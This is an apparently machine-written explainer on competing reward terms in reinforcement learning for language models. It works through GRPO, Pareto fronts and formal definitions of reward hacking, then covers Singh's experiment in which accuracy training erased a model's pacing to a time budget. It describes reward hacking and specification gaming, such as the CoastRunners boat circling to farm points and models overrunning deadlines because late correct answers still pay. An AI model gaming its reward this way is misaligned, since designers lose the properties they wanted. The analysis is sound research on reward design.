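# Competing reward terms in reinforcement learning: pacing against accuracy, and how a dominant reward erodes a secondary property

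## What does it mean for two reward terms to compete?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method has traditionally been used for games and robot control, and developers now also apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, distinguish two sources for the score. One is a separate model that estimates which answers people would prefer. The other is a direct check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests.

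Designers usually want a model to have several properties at once. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give the example of a model that has to be correct, concise, clear and safe. A reward term is the part of the training score that measures one such property. Two reward terms compete when a training step that raises one lowers the other. A step that raises a reward term can also weaken a property that no reward term measures.

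For example, a language model might have ten seconds to solve an arithmetic puzzle, and it should answer both correctly and in time. Singh trained a model with a similar pair of aims for *Interoception*, a 2026 Stanford course report. As the model's accuracy rose, its answer times stopped following the time limit.

### Policy, rollout and reward

A policy is the rule a program uses to choose an action at each step. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines it in its usual form, as a rule that gives every possible action a probability. For a language model, the actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the puzzle and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and training the policy changes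 these probabilities.

A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first token of reasoning to the final answer. The model draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities. Rollouts on the same puzzle will therefore differ in correctness and speed, and training depends on these differences.

In the example the reward arrives once, at the end of the rollout. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let f be 1 if the answer comes within ten seconds and 0 if it comes later. A designer who cares mostly about right answers might choose

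R = c + 0.2 × f

A correct answer in time then earns 1.2, a correct but late answer 1, a wrong answer in time 0.2, and a wrong and late answer 0. This is a weighted sum, the most common form of scalarisation (turning several reward terms into one number). Roijers and colleagues use weights that add up to 1, but which policy is best depends only on the ratio of the weights, here five to one.

Researchers disagree about whether a single reward can always capture an agent's goals. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals can be expressed as maximising a single reward signal. Roijers and colleagues describe situations in which combining several rewards into one fails or does harm. The weights may be unknown when training starts, people may be unable to state them, or people's preferences may not fit a weighted sum and the resulting problem may be too hard for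 standard algorithms. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object to how engineers choose the weights more than to the principle of using a single reward. Engineers typically pick some weights, train, and adjust the weights until the behaviour is acceptable, which Hayes and colleagues call "a semi-blind manual process". The engineers see only the results of the weightings they tried, and doubling a weight does not reliably double the corresponding outcome.

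### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

A reward changes nothing until an algorithm translates it into an update of the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm that Singh used, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, introduced it. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without this network. It samples a group of rollouts on the same problem and compares each rollout with the group's average. The result of the comparison is the advantage:

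advantage of rollout i = (reward of rollout i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. The update makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the reward comes only at the end, every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the reasoning that found the answer or the reasoning that ran past the time limit.

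*DeepSeekMath* also limits how far each update can go. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. A KL penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty is optional. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it but uses the same advantage formula, with rewards from a rule-based check.

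Suppose the model makes four attempts at one puzzle, with these invented results:

| Rollout | Time | c | f | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 s | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | +1.21 |
| B | 14 s | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.77 |
| C | 6 s | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.99 |
| D | 4 s | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.99 |

The mean reward is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. For rollout A, the calculation is (1.2 − 0.65) / 0.46, which gives about 1.21 with the unrounded standard deviation.

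The update makes rollout B, which was late, more likely and rollouts C and D, which were on time, less likely. The late rollout has an advantage of +0.77 and the advantages of the three on-time rollouts add up to −0.77, so on balance this group pushes the model towards lateness, even though every on-time rollout received a reward for being on time. This happens because the quick attempts in this group were mostly wrong and the correctness term outweighed the timing term, not because the formula penalises speed.

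Correctness is the dominant term here because in practice it determines which way training moves the model. Timing is a secondary property, which the designer wants but rewards too weakly to steer training. The reward weights alone don't determine which term dominates. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a GRPO advantage depends entirely on how a completion compares with its peers on the same prompt. In this group, rollout B keeps a positive advantage until the weight on timing passes two thirds, and another group would have a different threshold. If all four answers had come in time, the timing term would have raised every reward and the mean by 0.2, so it would not have affected the advantages.

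### A real trade-off, or slack?

When one property improves and another declines, the improvement sometimes required the decline, but not always. To find out, one has to compare policies on both objectives at once.

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of all policies that no other policy dominates. Once a policy is on the front, any gain on one objective requires a loss on another, but a policy off the front can be replaced by one that is better on some objective and no worse on the rest.

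Consider three versions of the puzzle-solving model, again with invented figures:

| Version | Correct | On time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 20% | 90% |
| End of training | 50% | 50% |
| An alternative | 55% | 70% |

Neither the starting model nor the alternative dominates the other, so a designer has to choose between them by deciding how much accuracy matters relative to punctuality. But the alternative dominates the model that training produced. If the alternative is attainable, the trained model could still improve on both objectives, and at least 20 of the 40 percentage points of punctuality lost in training were not needed for its gain in accuracy.

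A real trade-off and slack call for different remedies. In a real trade-off, the designer must choose the weights. With slack, every weighted sum with positive weights already ranks the alternative higher. Under R = c + 0.2 × f, for example, the alternative scores 0.69 on average and the trained model 0.60. Training has failed to reach the policy with the higher reward, so choosing different weights addresses at most part of the problem.

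Nobody can inspect the front directly. Finding one better policy proves there was slack, but even many disappointing runs can't rule it out, because a different method might have done better. Hayes and colleagues give the example of controlling a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly while losing little torque. A first study combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of combining them and found some policies that were better than the original ones.

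For language models the evidence is less direct. Lu and Jiang use the term cross-objective interference for cases where training on combined rewards improves some objectives and degrades others. They trained small models on mathematics for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method they tried, while the other two objectives improved. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the same procedure, eight of ten methods improved all three. The second result makes it hard to argue that the three objectives are inherently incompatible, but it doesn't prove that the first model could have become more concise and clear without losing accuracy, because each model has its own Pareto front.

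### Three ways to lose a property

A designer can lose a property by leaving it out of the reward, by giving it too little weight, or by measuring something else in its place. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) illustrates the first two with a household robot that has three rooms to clean.

**Omission** means leaving something that matters out of the reward. Suppose all three rooms matter equally, but the robot earns a reward only for the attic. It will rank a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, although the owner would rather have the two rooms. This reversal does not occur if the reward leaves out only the kitchen, so omission is not always harmful. In the puzzle example, omission means setting R = c and hoping the model keeps to the time limit anyway.

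**Too little weight.** Now suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the robot earns 1 for each. The robot will choose the attic and bedroom over the kitchen alone because they earn it 2 instead of 1, although the owner values the kitchen more (3 against 2.5). The four rollouts above show the same fault, because the reward includes timing but correctness outweighs it.

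In **mismeasurement**, the reward term is present, and may be large, but it tracks the wrong quantity. Suppose the designer wants pacing, meaning that the model thinks longer when its time budget is larger. The term f depends only on whether the answer is late, so a random guess after one second receives the full reward from f.

The best-known case of mismeasurement comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught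 fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players. The categories overlap here, because the case could equally be described as omission, since finishing had no reward of its own.

### Reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues offer a definition that does not depend on how the fault arose. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer actually wants, from the proxy reward that training maximises. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Formally, write J(π) for the average reward that policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

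J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, there is a move from one policy to another that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

This definition covers all three kinds of loss, provided the true reward gives the lost property enough weight for the loss to outweigh the gain. When the model went from 20% correct and 90% on time to 50% on both, the training reward, c + 0.2 × f, rose from 0.38 to 0.60. If the designer really values correctness and punctuality equally, the true reward fell from 1.1 to 1.0, and this is reward hacking. If the designer values correctness twice as much as punctuality, the true reward rose from 1.3 to 1.5, and the designer got what they wanted despite the same drop in punctuality. Whether the loss of a property counts as reward hacking therefore depends on how much the designer values each property, which designers often have not written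 down.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost any two reward functions are hackable if the set of policies includes every probabilistic policy. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one function is constant. They concede that unhackability is arguably too strict a standard, because a harmful policy change may be possible without training ever producing it. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

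*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition. It assumes a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward correlate, and counts optimisation as reward hacking only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. If true reward rises from 1.1 under the base policy to 1.3 and then falls to 1.2, this is not reward hacking under the definition, although the last stretch of training made the model worse. The broader definition is more useful for protecting a secondary property because it also covers losses that occur despite a net improvement.

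### Why the loss is silent

In the example, the training curve would not alert an engineer to the drop in punctuality, because the average reward rises from 0.38 to 0.60. Correctness adds 0.30, while the fall in punctuality from 90% to 50% subtracts only 0.08, leaving a net gain of 0.22. If the reward contains only correctness, the curve doesn't reflect punctuality at all.

Good results early in a run can create false confidence. Skalse and colleagues cite published experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. An engineer who checked the model's behaviour early and found it sound would have seen no reason in the training curve to check again.

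Adding the terms together also discards the information needed to diagnose a failure. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has knocked over a vase. If the robot was trained on a single reward, the only explanation it can give for not swerving is that swerving would have lowered the expected value by 3.451. Keeping the objectives separate could show that swerving would have nearly eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the risk of running into the family dog by 0.5%.

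## What happened when a model was trained for accuracy under a time budget?

A language model that could adjust its answer time to a stated budget lost that ability when Singh trained it on correctness alone. Before training, the model solved 15% of a set of arithmetic puzzles and took longer when it had more time. After training, it solved 55%, but its answer times were no longer related to the budget. Singh also tried several rewards designed to raise accuracy while preserving pacing, but none did both.

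*Interoception* is a student project for CS224R, Stanford's course on deep reinforcement learning, and is listed as a custom project in *CS224R Final Projects*. Nicole Ma, an undergraduate researcher, collaborated on the wider research effort and several of the experiments. The project covers one model and one task, and it simulates time in training instead of measuring it. Each setting has only one training run, so a difference between two runs could be due to chance.

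Singh points out that people wait for an answer in seconds, while developers usually control a model's reasoning in tokens. The time a given number of tokens takes depends on the hardware and on how many requests a server handles together. Earlier methods cut off, extend or penalise reasoning according to its length in tokens. Singh believes his study is the first to use reinforcement learning to match answer times to a budget in seconds, although *Timely Machine*, which appeared in January 2026, had already used it to train models to finish tasks within a time limit.

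### Puzzles, budgets and a simulated clock

The task is Countdown. Each puzzle gives the model a few numbers and a target, and the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals the target and uses each number exactly once. With the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the target 41, for example, 5 × 7 + 2 × 3 is a solution. A small program checks the answer. Singh chose Countdown because the model has to search for a solution, so more reasoning improves its chances and a time limit lowers its accuracy.

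Singh trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with about four billion parameters, using GRPO and LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The model reasons in chunks of up to 128 tokens. After each chunk it can continue or commit to an answer. An attempt ends when the model answers, when it has produced 16 chunks, or when the text reaches 2,048 tokens.

Singh deliberately disabled the hard time limit, so the model can keep working past the deadline. The limit would have cut long attempts short on small budgets, and the shorter times would have looked like pacing even if the model had not adjusted to the budget.

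A simulator called hwprop converts tokens into seconds, as if the model were running on an Nvidia A100. One token takes about 35 milliseconds and a full chunk about 4.5 seconds, and the clock reaches at most 50 to 72 seconds. Simulated time always rises with the number of tokens, so in this experiment the model could keep to its time budget by controlling the length of its reasoning. Singh writes that real times measured at evaluation lead to the same conclusions about pacing, but he gives no figures.

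Each puzzle has a random budget between 1 and 40 seconds. GRPO compares 16 attempts at the same puzzle, all with the same budget. If the budgets differed within a group, an attempt could beat the group's average simply because it had more time, and training would reinforce it for the wrong reason.

The prompt states the model's time budget. After each chunk, the model receives a message with the time elapsed and the time remaining, for example 8.5 seconds elapsed and 3.5 seconds remaining of a 12-second budget. On the shortest budgets, these messages arrive too late to help. A full first chunk, for example, overruns a three-second budget before the first message appears.

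The prompt also includes an instruction to answer when time has nearly run out, so the untrained model's pacing depends partly on following that instruction. Singh describes pacing as an ability that the prompt brings out. He also wrote a "strict" prompt with the same times but no instruction to answer.

Singh states that all main results use the prompt with the instruction, but his results table lists the correctness-only run under the strict prompt. He gives no correlation for the untrained model under the strict prompt, so the prompt could explain some of the difference between the two models in the main comparison. It is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because other runs also lost their pacing, and the table doesn't list the strict prompt for any of them.

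### How Singh measured pacing

Singh tested every model on the same 498 puzzles, which he had kept out of training. He measured pacing as the Pearson correlation between the commit time t and the budget T:

r = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(Tᵢ − T̄) / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

Here i runs over the puzzles the model answered, and t̄ and T̄ are the average commit time and the average budget. The value of r is close to 1 if the model's commit times rise in step with the budget, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

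A model that always took exactly twice its budget would have r = 1 and miss every deadline, so a high correlation does not mean that a model is on time. For some models, Singh therefore also reports the average of t/T, which shows how far they overran. His results tables do not give the share of answers that arrived within the budget, the figure a user with a deadline would probably want first.

The correlation also excludes every puzzle the model never answered. This doesn't affect r for the untrained model, which answered them all, but r for the model trained only on correctness is based on 58% of the puzzles.

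### The reward designs

With c again standing for correctness, the simplest reward ignores time:

R = c

Singh's original reward was a multiplicative gate, in which timing affects the score only if the answer is correct:

R = c × min(1, T/t)

A correct answer within the time budget earns a reward of 1. A correct answer that takes twice the budget earns 0.5, and one that takes four times the budget earns 0.25. A wrong answer earns 0 no matter how long it takes, so the model learns nothing about timing from a group of 16 wrong answers. This matters early in training, when the model gets most puzzles wrong.

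The additive reward pays for timing separately:

R = c + λ × f, where f = min(1, T/t)

The weight λ sets the size of the timing reward, and Singh tried values of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. A wrong answer now earns up to λ for arriving on time. An immediate guess still earns the full λ, as with the on-time term in the earlier example.

To reward the model for using its budget, Singh replaced f with an asymmetric Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that peaks when t equals T and has a different width on each side:

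R = c + 0.30 × f, where f = exp(−((t − T) / (σT))²)

A smaller σ means a harsher penalty. σ is 0.10 for late answers, and Singh tried 0.25, 0.17 and 0.10 for early ones. With a 20-second budget, an answer five seconds early gets f = 0.37 if σ is 0.25, but only 0.002 if σ is 0.10. An answer two seconds late gets 0.37, and an answer four seconds late gets 0.02.

Singh also designed a two-stage curriculum. In stage one he trained the model with the additive reward at λ = 0.30, and it learned to pace well. In stage two he continued training with R = c and a KL penalty of strength β, meant to keep the model close to the stage-one policy. He tried β = 0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

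The project counts six families of designs, but only these five have results. The sixth is a difficulty-aware reward:

R = c − γ × ρ × max(0, t − T) / t_max

In this formula ρ is the share of the group's attempts that solved the puzzle, γ sets the size of the penalty, and t_max scales the overrun. A late attempt receives three quarters of the full penalty if 12 of the group's 16 attempts are correct, and no penalty if none are. The reward would therefore push the model to hurry only on puzzles it can already solve. Singh implemented this reward but gave it lower priority and never obtained pacing results from it.

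### Results

The table gives Singh's results on the 498 test puzzles. The multiplicative and correctness-only runs lasted 500 training steps and the others 200.

| Training | Setting | Accuracy | Puzzles answered | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.15 | 100% | +0.79 |
| Multiplicative | | 0.41 | 78% | +0.16 |
| Correctness only | | 0.55 | 58% | −0.01 |
| Additive | λ = 0.10 | 0.39 | 52% | −0.09 |
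| Additive | λ = 0.15 | 0.50 | 58% | −0.06 |
| Additive (also stage one of the curriculum) | λ = 0.30 | 0.17 | 100% | +0.90 |
| Gaussian | σ = 0.25 for early answers | 0.17 | 100% | +0.92 |
| Gaussian | σ = 0.17 for early answers | 0.34 | 96% | −0.19 |
| Gaussian | σ = 0.10 for early answers | 0.21 | 100% | +0.88 |
| Curriculum, stage two | β = 0 | 0.33 | 39% | −0.02 |
| Curriculum, stage two | β = 0.0001 | 0.25 | 79% | +0.03 |
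| Curriculum, stage two | β = 0.001 | 0.34 | 46% | +0.02 |
| Curriculum, stage two | β = 0.01 | 0.35 | 44% | −0.04 |
| Curriculum, stage two | β = 0.1 | 0.32 | 45% | −0.04 |

No model combined high accuracy with a high correlation. Singh divides the models into two "basins". Models in the pacing basin had correlations of 0.79 or more and accuracies of 0.21 or less. Models in the correctness basin were more accurate, but their correlations were close to zero, apart from 0.16 for the multiplicative reward and −0.19 for one Gaussian run. Singh's table lists an accuracy of 0.25 for the curriculum run with β = 0.0001, which contradicts his statement that no run had an accuracy between 0.21 and 0.32. That run was still not a successful compromise, because its correlation was 0.03.

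The model lost most of its pacing when trained with the multiplicative reward, even though that reward penalized every late correct answer. A straight-line relationship with the budget accounted for 62% of the variation in commit times (the squared correlation) before training and 3% after. The trained model took 2.8 times its budget on average.

The correctness-only model left 42% of the puzzles unanswered, about 209 of the 498, because it was still reasoning when it reached the output limit. If Singh's table counts unanswered puzzles as wrong, which is the natural reading, about 95% of the answers it did give were correct, compared with 15% for the untrained model. This fits the reward, because a wrong answer and no answer both earn 0, so the model loses nothing by continuing to search until it finds an expression that works.

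Singh reports an average overrun of 4.3 times the budget for this model, but very short budgets can dominate an average of t/T. A model that spent 45 seconds on every puzzle would average about 4.3 on budgets spread evenly between 1 and 40 seconds. Its t/T would be 45 on a one-second budget and only 1.125 on a 40-second budget.

In the additive runs, the two smaller weights failed to preserve pacing. At λ = 0.30 the model kept its pacing and used about 0.9 of its budget on average, but its accuracy was only 0.17. This is not a clear improvement on the untrained model's 0.15, because the standard error with 498 puzzles is nearly two percentage points. A higher reward was also possible at λ = 0.30, where the model earned at most 0.47. The λ = 0.15 model would have earned 0.50 under the same reward from its accuracy alone.

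Between the two smaller weights, accuracy rose from 0.39 at λ = 0.10 to 0.50 at λ = 0.15, even though a larger timing bonus should reduce accuracy if timing and accuracy compete. The gap is too large to come from the choice of test puzzles, and the most likely explanation is that individual training runs differ by chance. Smaller gaps elsewhere in the table could have the same cause.

Two of the three Gaussian runs kept their pacing, with accuracies of 0.17 and 0.21. The run with σ = 0.17 lost its pacing, which Singh attributes to chance rather than to the value of σ.

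### One puzzle with a budget of 9.9 seconds

Singh illustrates the change with a puzzle that uses the numbers 29, 10, 8 and 21 and has a 9.9-second budget. The untrained model took 14.3 seconds to answer, 44% over the budget, while the model trained only for correctness took 39.5 seconds, about four times the budget. Singh does not say whether either answer was correct.

The chunk length gives a rough timeline. If every chunk was full, the clock messages came about every 4.5 seconds. At nine seconds, the untrained model had less than a second left, enough for about 25 tokens. It reasoned for one more chunk, then answered within a second of the next message. The correctness-only model received about six messages after its budget ran out before it answered.

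The same puzzle can show what each reward encourages. Suppose the model can solve it in 39.5 seconds but not in 9.9. It can give a wrong answer on time or a correct one late. The last column adds the ideal case, a correct answer exactly at the deadline.

| Reward | Wrong at 9.9 s | Correct at 39.5 s | Correct at 9.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplicative | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
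| Additive, λ = 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| Gaussian | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

Under all four rewards, the late correct answer earns more than the on-time wrong one. A designer who considers the deadline strict would want the opposite, or at least would not want to reward the late answer. When the model can solve the puzzle in time, the timing terms make a correct answer at the deadline earn more than one at 39.5 seconds, whereas under R = c the two earn the same.

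On this puzzle, the Gaussian reward also drops too quickly for late answers. An answer at 14.3 seconds receives practically nothing for timing, just like one at 39.5 seconds, so once the model is a few seconds late, it has almost no incentive to answer faster.

### Pacing first, correctness second

Singh used the curriculum to try to protect pacing that the model had already learned. The correlation was 0.90 after stage one but close to zero after stage two at every value of β, while accuracy rose from 0.17 to between 0.25 and 0.35. Singh concludes that a KL penalty towards a pacing policy is not enough to preserve pacing when the reward covers only correctness.

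In the run with β = 0, which had no penalty, 200 steps of training on correctness still removed the pacing that stage one had reinforced.

The other four runs are harder to interpret. The model trained with the strongest penalty, β = 0.1, was almost identical to the model trained without a penalty, with accuracies of 0.32 and 0.33 respectively. Increasing β should preserve some pacing and limit the gain in accuracy, because the penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point, the stage-one policy. Either the strongest penalty was still far too weak, or it was not holding the model to that policy.

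There is some reason to suspect the second explanation. Singh's table calls β `kl_tau`, which is a setting in prime-rl, the training software he used. According to *Algorithms*, a manual page from the software's developer, Prime Intellect, `kl_tau` penalises the distance between the current policy and the policy that generated the rollouts. That policy is normally about one training step old. The penalty limits how far the model moves in each step, but its reference point moves with the model, so over 200 steps the model could move far from the stage-one policy without ever incurring a large penalty.

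This may not be how Singh's runs worked. The software changed during 2026, and Singh doesn't state which version he used. In April, Prime Intellect's documentation described a default training objective with no KL term. In May, the company's *Bring Your Own Algorithms* called the policy that generated the rollouts the "reference policy", which a user could easily have mistaken for a fixed earlier model. Singh may also have written his own penalty. Until someone checks the code, the experiment is weak evidence against KL penalties as a way of preserving pacing.

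### Singh's diagnosis

Singh's explanation is that training on outcomes improves correctness first. In a search task, he argues, more time can only help the model find the right answer, so any reward for correctness keeps pushing it to spend more time. If timing has no reward, nothing pushes the model to spend less.

His separate explanation for the multiplicative reward is that it combines timing and correctness in a single number, so training cannot preserve timing on its own. The additive and Gaussian rewards separate the two, but he thinks they only move the model to a different point on the same trade-off. He concludes that a solution must make pacing "competitive with, not merely additive to, correctness".

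The diagnosis fits the correctness-only run well, since it explains why the model overran short budgets and kept searching until it ran out of room. It is less complete for the additive runs with small weights, where timing was also rewarded. For the diagnosis to apply to those runs, the timing term must have been too weak. This is plausible, but Singh did not measure the strength of the two terms during training.

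The diagnosis also explains only part of the fall in the correlation. Singh describes the models in the correctness basin as stopping once they have solved the puzzle, whatever the budget. On a 40-second budget, such a model might answer correctly after 20 seconds. This lowers the correlation, because a model with perfect pacing would have used the full 40 seconds, though many users would be happy to have the answer early. Overruns on short budgets are clearly a loss, but whether early answers on long budgets are also a loss depends on why the designer wanted pacing.

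Singh did not test the diagnosis directly. He could repeat the training on a task where extra reasoning helps less, and he accepts that the trade-off might be different there. His results also don't rule out a model that is both accurate and well paced. *Engagement Process* (2026) reports a related experiment with token budgets, in which a model learned to answer both correctly and within its budget on most problems.

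### Limitations

Singh lists four limitations. The simulated clock leaves out the delays on a real server when it groups requests together or when requests compete for the same hardware. He tested only one model on one task. He ran each setting only once, so he cannot separate the effect of a setting from chance. He also has no result for the difficulty-aware reward, which he calls "the most principled untested lever". He warns that a single correlation can hide a mixture of very fast and very slow answers, and recommends running each setting several times and reporting the full spread of commit times.

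Singh does not list the differences in training between the rows of his table, but they limit what one can conclude from it. The same reward, R = c, produced an accuracy of 0.55 when he trained the original model for 500 steps with the strict prompt, and 0.33 when he trained the stage-one model for 200 steps without a KL penalty. The gap of 22 percentage points must therefore come from the starting model, the prompt, the length of training or chance.

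## Can a model learn to be both on time and accurate?

A model can learn to be both on time and accurate, at least on problems where it had been reasoning longer than it needed to. *Engagement Process* reports the clearest case. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a model trained to respect the budget solved 73.3% of hard mathematics problems correctly and within the limit. A copy trained only for correctness did so on 28.4%, although its overall accuracy was slightly higher. This experiment differed from Singh's in that late answers earned nothing and the model could shorten its reasoning a great deal before its accuracy suffered.

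### A reward that pays nothing for late answers

The model was Qwen3-8B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. It trained on the hardest problems in DeepMath-103K, a mathematics dataset. Each problem had a randomly chosen budget of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. The prompt described the urgency in words, from a request for an immediate answer to an assurance that there was plenty of time to think.

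The reward was a hard gate. With L for the length of the attempt in tokens and B for the budget:

R = c if L ≤ B, and R = 0 otherwise

For comparison, the researchers trained two more copies of the model with R = c. One could write up to 8,000 tokens in training, the same limit as under the hard gate, and the other up to 16,000. All three models trained for 90 steps with GRPO on the same problems. The test used 1,000 other problems and a limit of 32,768 tokens, so the models could overrun every budget. The table compares the two models trained with the 8,000-token limit.

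| Budget | Reward | Correct and in budget | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Correctness only | 28.4% | 78.6% | 1,892 |
| 1,000 | Hard gate | 73.3% | 76.5% | 472 |
| 2,000 | Correctness only | 55.7% | 77.2% | 1,755 |
| 2,000 | Hard gate | 69.1% | 69.1% | 522 |
| 4,000 | Correctness only | 69.6% | 79.4% | 2,444 |
| 4,000 | Hard gate | 75.5% | 76.3% | 1,028 |
| 8,000 | Correctness only | 79.5% | 81.1% | 2,413 |
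| 8,000 | Hard gate | 78.3% | 78.3% | 1,124 |

Over all 1,000 problems, the hard-gate model was correct and within budget on 74%, against 59% for the correctness-only model. Its advantage is largest at 1,000 tokens and disappears at 8,000, a budget that correct answers rarely exceeded anyway. (The average lengths are uncertain. A shorter table in the same paper gives 421 tokens for the hard-gate model at the smallest budget and 1,409 at the largest.)

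Accuracy over all the problems was lower with the hard gate, at about 75% compared with 79%. Half of that gap comes from the 2,000-token budget, where the hard-gate model was less accurate than it was with 1,000 tokens. A larger budget should not lower accuracy, so chance probably explains part of the gap.

Training on correctness alone shortened the model's answers, the opposite of what Singh saw. On the 1,000-token problems, the untrained model wrote 7,554 tokens on average and got 40.7% right. After correctness-only training with the 8,000-token limit, it wrote 1,892 tokens and got 78.6% right. The limit probably helped, because an attempt that reached 8,000 tokens without an answer received no reward. With the 16,000-token limit, the model still wrote 5,120 tokens on these problems, and only 3.7% of its answers were both correct and within budget. A shorter training limit therefore acts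 as a weak deadline that is the same for every problem.

### Why a discount for lateness can reward lateness

Under Singh's multiplicative reward, a late correct answer lost only part of its value, and the model still overran. The hard gate removes all of that value.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A model has a budget of T = 10 seconds. Its answer is correct with probability 0.15 if it stops at 10 seconds and 0.50 if it stops at 23 seconds. These figures are close to Singh's. His untrained model had an accuracy of 0.15, and he puts the median answer time of one of his more accurate models at about 23 seconds. The table gives the average reward for each choice.

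| Reward | Stop at 10 s | Stop at 23 s |
|---|---|---|
| Soft discount, c × min(1, T/t) | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Hard gate | 0.15 | 0 |
| Additive bonus, λ = 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Additive bonus, λ = 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Under the soft discount, a model that overruns loses more than half the value of each correct answer but gives more than three times as many correct answers, so overrunning increases its total reward.

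The general condition follows from writing p(t) for the probability of a correct answer if the model stops at time t. After the deadline, the average reward is p(t) × T/t. This exceeds the reward for stopping at the deadline, p(T), whenever

p(t) / p(T) > t / T

The model does better to overrun the deadline as long as its probability of success grows more than proportionally with time. In the example, time grows by a factor of 2.3 and the probability by a factor of 3.3. If the probability at 23 seconds were below 0.345, the model would do better to stop at the deadline.

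The same formula explains how answer times can stop following the budget even though the reward includes it. The budget T multiplies the rewards for any two late stopping times equally, so it doesn't affect which is higher. Cutting the budget from 10 seconds to 5, for example, halves both rewards. For every short budget, the best late stopping time is therefore the same t, the one where p(t)/t is highest.

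This calculation assumes the model chooses when to stop without knowing whether it has solved the problem. In Countdown it can check its arithmetic, which strengthens the incentive to overrun. If the model reaches the deadline without a solution, guessing earns almost nothing, but under the soft discount a later solution still earns something, so it should keep searching no matter how slowly its chances improve.

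With the additive bonus, stopping on time pays only if the bonus is large enough:

λ > (p(t) − p(T)) / (1 − T/t)

In the example, the threshold is 0.35 / 0.565, or about 0.62. It changes as the model improves. If training raised the probability at 23 seconds to 0.80 and left the other unchanged, λ would have to exceed 1.15. A weight based on the untrained model's abilities may therefore be too small later in the run.

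However, average reward doesn't fully predict the result of training. At λ = 0.30, the late answer in the example earns the higher average reward, but Singh's model at that weight stayed close to its budget and never became accurate.

The hard gate needs no such threshold, because a late answer earns nothing, whatever the model's ability. But a wrong answer that is on time also earns nothing, so the model has no incentive to stop when it can't solve the problem. And if every attempt in a GRPO group is wrong or late, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. With 16 attempts per group, this would happen in about 7% of groups for a model with a 15% chance of answering correctly in time, and in about 85% for a model with a 1% chance.

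In *Engagement Process*, the untrained Qwen3-8B solved none of the 243 test problems that had a 1,000-token budget within that budget. It solved 22.8% of those with an 8,000-token budget in time, so training probably began to work on the larger budgets, and the habit of writing less then carried over to the smaller ones. Training only on tight budgets might produce no learning.

### Learning punctuality from examples

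*Timely Machine* avoids that difficulty by showing the model solutions that were finished on time. Its method, Timely-RL, starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, and then applies reinforcement learning. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, produced a million worked solutions under varying time limits, with a timer it could check as it worked. The smaller model, again Qwen3-8B, learned from these to check the timer and finish in time.

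Reinforcement learning then used this reward for reasoning problems:

- 0 for a late answer
- 0.1 for a wrong answer on time
- 0.6 + 0.4 × sin(π/2 × t/T) for a correct answer on time

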